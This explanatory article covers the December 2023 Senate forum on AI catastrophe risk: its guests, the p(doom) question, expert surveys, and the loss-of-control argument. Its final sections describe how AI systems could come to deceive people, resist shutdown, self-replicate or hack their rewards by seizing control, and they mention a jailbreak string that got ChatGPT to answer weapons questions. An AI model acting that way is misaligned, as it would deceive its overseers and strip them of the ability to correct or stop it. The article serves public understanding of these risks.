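# The December 2023 Senate forum on AI risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios

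## How the forum came about and who took part

On 6 December 2023, four United States senators met seventeen invited experts behind closed doors to discuss whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what Congress should do about it. The hosts were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans. The meeting, officially titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", was the eighth of nine "AI Insight Forums" the senators held that autumn. Schumer began by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity.

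### The year before the forum

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a year before the forum. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) told the senators that such systems could by then hold a conversation, translate, write poetry and computer code, and do well on many standardised tests, though they still made silly mistakes. The speed of the change alarmed some researchers as much as the abilities did. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) pointed out that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten.

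In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any more powerful model, but no leading laboratory did so. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two computer scientists who would later attend the forum, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The letter had nearly 34,000 signatures by December, according to Miller (2023) in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running log of the forums on the website Tech Policy Press.

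In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Their signatures made it harder to treat the fear as one that only outsiders held.

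A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a public hearing on the subject on 25 July 2023, with testimony from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the printed record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed dangers that ran up to "potentially even human extinction" and called for a regulatory agency. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when machines would reach human levels of broad competence. Amodei said that bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already here, that misuse of more capable systems would come next, and that models autonomous enough to threaten humanity were further off. He spent his few minutes on misuse, particularly the possibility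 that AI would let many more people do harm with biology.

President Biden acted before Congress did, issuing an executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. A later president can revoke an executive order, as Donald Trump did with this one in January 2025, so rules that would outlast an administration had to come from Congress.

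### What an Insight Forum was

Schumer had announced the forums in June 2023, in a speech that CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank, hosted and transcribed. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated matters. Schumer argued that AI would have changed by the time Congress acted on what it learned that way. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, union leaders and sceptics around one table, doing "years of work in a matter of months". His list of ten topics already included "guarding against doom-day scenarios", so the theme of the eighth forum predates the July hearing.

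At the first forum, on 13 September, Schumer said that the job of legislators was to "listen and learn" and that the committees would then lead (*Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). The forums themselves did not write law. Fortune (2023) described the series as nine listening sessions. In May 2024 the hosts published a policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wrote in it that they had "acted as moderators" and had invited every senator and the relevant staff.

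Holding the forums behind closed doors drew criticism from the start. More than sixty-five senators came to the first one, where the guests included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, but the senators could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent", Miller reports. The hosts argued that privacy encouraged candour, because experts who seldom met could challenge one another without performing for an audience. Both arguments have merit, but the closed sessions make it harder to find out now what was said.

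The July hearing left a fuller public record than the Insight Forums did. At the hearing, the witnesses took an oath, the clerk noted which senators were present, and the government printed the proceedings together with the witnesses' prepared statements. The Insight Forums were closed to the press and not broadcast, and the Senate published no transcript. Instead, the organisers asked each guest for a written statement of up to five pages before the event.

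Saying that the seventeen guests "testified" is therefore imprecise, although people involved used the word themselves. The roadmap describes participants at the fourth forum as testifying, and Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, called the event a hearing and her own paper testimony. But none of the published accounts mentions an oath, and the written statements are best read as position papers, not as records of what anyone said. The filed copy of Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) is dated 29 November, a week before the meeting. The file name of Cummings's *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2023) contains the word "late", so the deadline may have slipped for some.

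### The morning of 6 December

Schumer told the Senate that day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, that the session was due to begin at 10:30 in the Kennedy Caucus Room of the Russell Senate Office Building, with a forum on national security to follow at three o'clock. Schumer and Young were to lead a first hour on long-term risks, and Rounds and Heinrich a second hour on solutions. Split evenly, the two hours would give each of the seventeen guests about seven minutes if no senator spoke.

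Miller found the room more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staff, but with fewer senators. Besides the four hosts, her log lists only two who attended at least part of the forum: Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats.

The text of Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, recalled the pause letter and asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass the smartest humans. He wanted a discussion in "concrete and sober terms", and set out five matters for it:

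- The case for and against publishing a model's weights. These are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Most of the guests call this "open source".
- The push to build AI so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god".
- How advanced systems will behave towards one another as they spread and people supervise them less.
- What the next breakthrough after language models might be, and how many more separate present systems from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
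- Whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the work down.

Schumer also asked for fresh comparisons, because he was tired of hearing that AI was the new fire or electricity, or the equal of nuclear power or bioweapons. He called AI the "ultimate dual-use technology", less innocuous than electricity but, in most of its uses, less dangerous than nuclear power. The guests had already filed their papers, which contained the old comparisons. Ng, in *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, likened AI to electricity and the internet. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons because the world had seen what those weapons do and had no such evidence about AI. Omaar used a less familiar comparison, the old worry that a particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

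Someone who thinks of AI as electricity will tend to regulate its uses one by one, while someone who thinks of it as plutonium will want to control who may make it.

People in the room told Axios that Schumer asked the question about p(doom) (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023), and Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up. The question does not appear in the published opening statement.

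### The seventeen guests

| Participant | Post | Type of body |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Co-founder and chief science officer, Anthropic | AI laboratory |
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | AI laboratory |
| Martin Casado | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Investor |
| Andrew Ng | Managing general partner, AI Fund | Investor |
| Vijay Balasubramaniyan | Chief executive and co-founder, Pindrop | Voice-security company |
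| Robert Playter | Chief executive, Boston Dynamics | Robotics company |
| Rocco Casagrande | Executive chairman, Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity consultancy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | University |
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, University of California, Berkeley | University |
| Renée Cummings | Assistant professor of data science, University of Virginia | University |
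| Alexander Titus | Principal scientist, Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California | University |
| Huey-Meei Chang | Senior China science and technology specialist, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Think tank within a university |
| Hodan Omaar | Senior policy analyst, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Think tank |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research nonprofit |
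| Janet Haven | Executive director, Data & Society | Research nonprofit |
| Amanda Ballantyne | Director, AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Trade union body |
| Okezue Bell | President, Fidutam | Advocacy group |

Seven of the seventeen guests came from companies or investment firms, but only two of those seven came from laboratories building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Google and Meta sent nobody. Meta's absence is odder, because its Llama models were the best-known models with open weights, and the first item on Schumer's list was whether to publish weights. Ballantyne was one of only two people to attend more than one forum in the series. She had also attended the second, on innovation.

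### What the public record holds

The official page, the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, has statements from all of the seventeen guests except Ballantyne and Chang. Chang's paper, which she wrote with her colleague William Hannas, is on Schumer's website, and the roadmap's appendix links to it. Ballantyne has only an entry for the earlier forum, in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

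Other sources besides these sixteen papers include Schumer's opening remarks, a short *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), a one-paragraph summary in the roadmap that names no guest, and what people told reporters afterwards. The press accounts agree on the outline. Attendees described a clear divide over how large the risks are, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* (2023), and the roadmap's summary also describes the guests as differing "substantially" in their level of concern.

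There is less evidence for anything beyond that outline. Miller quotes four guests by name on the discussion (Bourgon, Russell, Bell and Omaar), none of whom worked for a laboratory or an investor. Attendees also told her that others in the room quickly shut down the idea that talk of catastrophe serves large AI companies by inviting rules that keep out their rivals. Nobody outside the room can check how many guests rejected that idea, or whether its supporters gave way or just stopped talking. Nor can outsiders check what the senators asked after the opening or whether anyone changed their mind. The written statements are solid evidence of what the guests wanted Congress to believe, but weak evidence of what was said in the discussion.

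### The terms and the four positions

Most of the doomsday discussion was about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, define it as AI that equals or exceeds human cognitive skills across most tasks. This definition was far from settled. The Washington Examiner set a lower bar, describing AGI as AI smarter than the average human, and Omaar proposed a new institute whose work would include agreeing on a definition and devising tests for AGI. Two guests who gave different odds of an AGI disaster may have been talking about different kinds of system.

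Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Haven accepted that the industry uses the term this way but objected that the definition is too narrow, since a system can perfectly follow its developer's wishes when those wishes are bad. Several guests feared that if alignment failed in a very capable system, it would lead to loss of control, where people could no longer correct or stop an AI that was acting against their interests.

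An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. Omaar grouped the ways AI could cause such an outcome into three kinds. A system might do harm that nobody intended, for instance by launching weapons. Someone might use a system to do harm on purpose, such as a terrorist group that uses it to help design a pathogen. Or AI might upset a wider balance, for example by making one nuclear power believe it could destroy another's means of retaliation. Only the first kind depends on the system being misaligned, so someone who thinks loss of control is far-fetched can still worry about catastrophe.

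Participants took four main positions in their statements. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon argued that people could lose control of advanced AI and that governments must act before such systems exist. Ng, who used the heading "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe", argued most plainly that the danger is exaggerated. Haven gave priority to harms already happening in policing, medical care and work, and argued that laws against them would also build the means to catch later dangers. The fourth position was that developers and government should measure specific dangers, starting with biological weapons. Amodei had pressed the concern about biological weapons in July, and his co-founder Kaplan represented Anthropic at the forum.

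These camps overlap. Haven also wanted mandatory testing, and Omaar, who mocked talk of "God-like AI", still concluded that policymakers would have to contend with the potential risks of AGI. Hannas and Chang fit none of the four camps. They said they were offering no solution to the safety problem. They worried that Washington could not judge how fast it was safe to go without knowing how fast China was moving, and they asked for a national centre to find out.

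## The question about the probability of doom

Schumer asked each of the seventeen guests for their p(doom) for AGI and, Miller reports, their "p(hope)", presumably the chance that AGI turns out well. Each guest had thirty seconds or less to answer, so the round took at most eight and a half minutes of the two-hour meeting. Guests told Miller and Axios that hearing the term p(doom) in the Senate was "surreal", though Bourgon found it encouraging that senators took the subject seriously enough to ask.

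### The answers on record

Bourgon gave a figure in the double digits, meaning 10% or more. He told Miller that he saw little use in an exact number, and that a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17% with one bullet in six chambers) were all "unacceptably high" odds.

Omaar told Miller that her p(doom) for AGI was roughly what she would give for other hypothetical and unproven risks, and she again used the example of physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. She did not give a number, but the comparison suggests a very low one. However, physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator produces had struck the Earth for billions of years without harm, and there is no comparable record for machines more capable than people.

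Russell rejected the question, for reasons discussed in a separate section below. He also told Miller that "a number of people" had answered zero. An unnamed participant told Axios that people either gave widely varying answers or declined to give one. None of these accounts names anyone who said zero or records anyone's p(hope). Bengio's answer that morning is not public either. Elsewhere in 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Bourgon's MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

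Schumer declined to give Axios a number of his own. He said some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected, but he did not say which. The Washington Examiner reports that Young told reporters there were many gradations of risk between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", though it would be easy to sort every risk into one or the other. He wanted a vocabulary for those gradations and a way to measure them.

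Young gave his own answer three months later, when Casado interviewed him at a conference held by Andreessen Horowitz, Casado's firm. Casado ended the interview by asking for Young's p(doom), a question he said Young had asked him at the forum. Miller and Axios attribute the question to Schumer, but the two senators led that hour together, so both versions may be right. In the transcript, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024), Young put his p(doom) at "low, but not non-existent" and admitted that optimism influenced his answer. He said that most doomsday scenarios were improbable but would be very damaging, so the country needed to hedge against them. He thought the first step was to study them properly, before taking more expensive action that might deprive humanity of the benefits of AI.

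Casado then asked whether a catastrophe for humanity was more likely with AI or without it. Young expected some instability in the short run, while people worked out countermeasures, but thought AI could reduce the risk in the long run. This second question covers every kind of catastrophe, including a pandemic or a war that AI might help prevent, so a person could give AI a substantial p(doom) and still think humanity is safer with it.

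### Who said zero

Russell told Miller that the estimates of zero "coincided almost perfectly" with a financial interest, such as working for an AI company or investing in one. He was disappointed by how much people's interests dictated their beliefs. He was also a little surprised that the senators had invited guests with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

Nobody outside the room can check this, because there is no public list of who said zero, but some of the written evidence fits. Ng (2023) played down the danger in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, and he manages an investment firm.

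It would be strange if Mądry or Kaplan had told the Senate that the risk was zero, given what they and their chief executives had said elsewhere. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, wrote of "increasing risks" and described his company's safety work with a specific focus on catastrophe. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, introduced Anthropic as a safety and research company whose founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade. Their chief executives had gone further. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", a remark Tegmark repeated to the senators in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on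 the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Russell's remark and these papers can both be true. If four of the seven guests from companies and investment firms said zero and nobody else did, then everyone who said zero had money at stake, even though the other three answered differently. But the papers rule out the broader claim that people in the AI business deny the danger.

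Financial interest is also a poor guide here because it could lead people to either play down the risk or play it up. An investor may fear that talk of doom will bring regulation, while a large laboratory might welcome rules that keep out smaller rivals. Bourgon has no shares to protect, but he leads an institute devoted to this danger. Motives are a reason to examine someone's argument more closely, but they don't show whether it is right.

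### What a single number leaves out

As reporters relayed his question, Schumer did not specify how bad an outcome had to be to count as doom, so one person could honestly have given him very different answers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave two estimates in 2023, which *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces. He put a 20% chance on most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period.

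The question had no deadline either. Three estimates by AI researchers, collected in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), show why this is a problem. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date in the interview cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams gave the highest figure, but his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's if he expects governments to step in.

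A p(doom) "for AGI" is also ambiguous because it may or may not assume that AGI arrives. A guest who sees a 20% chance of disaster if AGI arrives, and a 25% chance that it ever does, could answer 20%, or could multiply the two and answer 5%.

The probability also depends on what people do about the danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards specific to AI, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24. With what the researchers called "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10%. The researchers counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so these are not estimates of the chance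 of extinction.

Better wording would fix much of this, but probability would still suit randomness better than ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, considers this the deeper problem. Lohn works at the Georgetown centre that employed Chang. His example is estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

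- You know of one star among six faces, so the evidence in favour comes to 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One in three of the faces you have seen has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3, or 33%.
- Only two faces are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars. Lohn calls this 4/6, or 67%, the Plausibility.

Most of the evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is missing. Lohn divides an expert's judgement into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to one. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance would give a probability of 25%. So would an expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, because the evidence for catastrophe is still a quarter of the total evidence. The first expert has good grounds for thinking that catastrophe probably will not happen, while the second knows almost nothing. Lohn suggests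 that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as asking for the probability.

### Russell's decision problem

Russell's objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the event and the date. He told Miller that the threat is "not a probability, it's a decision problem". The senators asking about doom could affect how likely it was, whereas forecasting the weather does not change it.

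Suppose Congress is considering a rule that would require developers to prove they can shut down a very capable system before releasing it, and three advisers estimate the chance of disaster with and without the rule.

| Adviser | Without the rule | With the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| B | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| C | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 points |

To give a single p(doom), each adviser must also guess what Congress will do. If they all think the rule has an even chance of passing, A answers 11%, halfway between 20% and 2%. B answers 19.5% and C answers 1.75%. Once Congress passes the rule, A's figure falls to 2%, although A has learned nothing new about AI.

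The single numbers are also a poor guide to policy. B sounds the most worried but has the least reason to support the rule, because B thinks it would hardly help. C sounds relaxed but has more reason than B to support it. *If Anyone Builds It*, which rates the danger very high, makes a similar complaint. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it could but will not. If listeners mistake the second view for the first, they may give up on precautions that would have worked.

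Still, Russell overstates the point when he says that the threat is not a probability. Whether the rule is worth having depends on its cost, the size of the loss, and how much the rule reduces the probability of that loss. On A's figures, the rule is worth having if the loss would be at least 5.6 times the cost. The threshold is 40 times on C's figures and 100 times on B's. Many people would say that the death of everyone easily exceeds all three thresholds, which is close to Bourgon's view. But for someone who puts the risk at one in ten million, a figure that Ng has used in a calculation, even a perfect rule is worth having only if the loss is at least ten million times the cost. Senators who take Russell's advice therefore need to estimate the risk both with and without the rule, while Schumer asked for only one probability.

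Their third choice, which Young favoured, is to study the danger first and act later. That is sensible if the studies produce an answer before the danger arrives and while action is still possible. Russell would put the burden of proof on the sceptics. He told Miller that people are entitled to doubt the risk if they already know how to solve the problem, and that nobody at the forum had claimed to know. A sceptic can reply that the lack of a solution matters only if the problem is real.

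### What surveys of experts found

Seventeen invited guests are a small and unusual sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that put similar questions to researchers who had published in the field. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast and why they disagree. A panel of AI experts answered it between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in its slow scenario AI is a capable assistant.

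| Survey | Event | Date or condition | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | No date | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause the same outcome | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
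| Forecasting Research Institute | The same event | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, so Bourgon's double-digit estimate was not unusual. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, which means an answer of zero was not unusual either. Kauk also put that question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, but thinks their answers probably reflected what people had written.

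The researchers' answers are not quite coherent. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one of the three questions, so they did not necessarily contradict themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They also warn that AI researchers are not known to be good at forecasting, and that only 15% of those they contacted took part. The forum's guests, who had thirty seconds to answer an oral question, were hardly in a better position to give a reliable estimate.

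The survey also measured something like p(hope). Researchers divided 100% among outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 64% gave some chance to both extremes. About 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists put at least 5% on an extremely bad one. So a guest who gave Schumer a high p(hope) might also have had a high p(doom).

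Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures concern a different event and a different group of people, so they are not a direct update. They are mainly useful for showing how much the estimates depend on conditions. For the same event by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. The experts considered smaller disasters much more likely, with a median of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some forecasters argued in their written reasons that such disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Others disagreed, so the forecasts depended partly on what people expected governments to do.

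### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

More time might not have helped the guests agree. In April and May 2023 the same institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The worried group were experts in the subject, and nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

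The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap does not show how divided opinion is in general. It is more informative that the gap persisted even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worriers 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

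They differed over what would follow. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worriers started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly once something more intelligent appeared. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

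Participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that answering it would close only about 5% of the gap. The question mattered to the sceptics because a real demonstration would shift their views, which theoretical arguments had not done.

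The two groups disagreed much less over a longer period. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worriers' was 40%. The worriers expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

Six of the worriers lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to the risk after the release of GPT-4. This illustrates Russell's argument, since they changed their forecasts because they expected people to act differently. Some sceptics did not think that a low probability justified doing nothing. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

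## The view that people could lose control of advanced AI

Bourgon's double-digit estimate and Russell's refusal to give one both rested on an argument that they shared, in outline, with Bengio. The three men wrote separately and described different mechanisms, but each took the senators through roughly the same steps:

1. Developers may soon build AGI.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system goals that reliably match what people want.
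3. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from correcting it or turning it off.
4. Building one with present knowledge therefore risks a loss of control, and possibly human extinction.

This view does not assume that a machine would be conscious or hate anyone. In a footnote to his forum statement, Russell complained that films such as *Terminator* had taught people to fear machines waking up, when the real problem is competence. A chess program, for example, beats a person because it plays better.

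The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to find this sort of argument unpersuasive. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls arguing in January 2025 that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks his old objections have well-known answers, though he remains very unsure how worried to be. Russell would answer that AI researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. If a system reliably steers towards a harmful result, it matters little whether "want" is the right word for what happens inside it.

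### How near they thought AGI was

The most definite forecast came from Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023. He was 95% confident that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away (2028 to 2043). Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range had been 20 to 100 years. In his forum statement, he put AGI "a few years to a few decades" away and wrote that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, gave the same range.

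Bourgon gave no date of his own but reported that a growing number of researchers thought human-level AI was increasingly likely within a decade, and potentially within a few years. Russell also gave no date, but wrote that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than previously estimated.

In *Written Testimony*, Russell (2023) told the July hearing that building bigger language models with more data and computing power was unlikely by itself to produce AGI. He also described what the models still lacked, though much of that description is now out of date.

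| What language models lacked in July 2023, according to Russell | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Correct addition of numbers with many digits | Models have solved famous open problems in mathematics |
| Extended deliberation before answering | Models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer |
| Planning and managing activity over long periods | Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
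| Cumulative discovery, like the centuries of physics behind the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO | Models build on earlier work to find new results, most clearly in mathematics, but people still plan and build the great instruments |
| A consistent internal model of the world | Still disputed, partly because nobody can fully read a model's internal workings |

Bengio's range begins in 2028, so nobody can judge his forecast yet, but progress since 2023 fits the early end better than the late end. He later told a conference that AI would reach human level at programming in five years, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Gowers reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving research to work on AI safety,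 partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and partly because of the risk of extinction.

It may never be possible to say exactly when AGI arrived. At the forum, Bengio defined it as AI that matches or surpasses people in "most or all" knowledge work, and AI could reach "most" years before it reaches "all". By February 2026 he was calling human-level AGI a "meaningless" marker, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), because systems would be very weak in some ways and still dangerous in the wrong hands. Bourgon's institute instead shortened its timeline. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025) does not rule out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two". This is a much weaker claim than a prediction, and 2027 passing without such AI would not refute it.

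Russell's case for acting did not depend on AGI arriving soon, because he thought it better to prepare and have time to spare than to prepare too late. He told the July hearing that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to trust an expert who says that something is far off. It does not help estimate when AGI will come, since experts have also promised technologies that took far longer than they expected.

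### How a system could acquire the wrong goals

Russell's main example was the King Midas problem. In the legend, Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food turned to gold too. AI designers have traditionally given a machine a fixed objective and let it find a way to achieve it, which means any mistake in the objective carries over into the machine's behavior.

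Russell thought social media had already shown this on a small scale. Companies set their recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks or engagement. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they like, or by gradually changing them until they are easier to predict. Researchers still disagree about how much these algorithms have polarised people. The companies could also have changed the algorithms at any time, so the example shows how an objective can go wrong, but not how people lose control. Russell's argument about losing control concerned more intelligent systems, which could acquire resources, deceive people about their intentions or act first to prevent interference, all to achieve their original objective.

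Russell thought the problem was worse with language models because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, and people write with goals in mind, such as selling a product or winning an election. He expected models to pick up these goals as "modes" that something in a conversation could switch on, much as a multilingual model has a mode for each language. He pointed to a February 2023 exchange between the journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Sydney produced pages of text about its love for Roose and told him to leave his wife, although he kept trying to change the subject to things like garden rakes.

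These two parts of Russell's case are in tension. The Midas problem is frightening because the machine relentlessly pursues one aim, whereas the imitation problem produces a jumble of aims. Russell imagined a model persuading one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Such a model could do a lot of damage, but it would be bad at carrying out a plot. The concern grows if later training gives the model steadier aims, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

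Bengio did discuss training by reward. He gave the senators three reasons why an autonomous system could end up with harmful goals:

- Someone could give it one on purpose, most simply by telling it to put its own survival first. Some AI researchers have said publicly that they would like AI to replace humanity, and Bengio thought that acting on such a wish should be a crime.
- Developers do not know how to make goals and safety rules stick. Researchers had found a string of characters that, when typed before a request, got ChatGPT to answer questions that its training should have made it refuse, including how to build weapons.
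- The system could adopt reward as a goal in itself. Nobody can write human morality down as a formula, so developers reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour. A capable system might then take control from its operators in order to supply its own rewards. Bengio called this reward hacking, and cited theoretical results that it happens if the system is capable enough. Those results rest on assumptions about how the system learns and plans.

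Bengio argued that understanding an instruction is different from following it, in response to the common objection that a very intelligent system would understand what people really meant. At the July hearing, he compared setting a goal for an AI to writing a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a company can understand the intent of an agreement and still exploit its wording.

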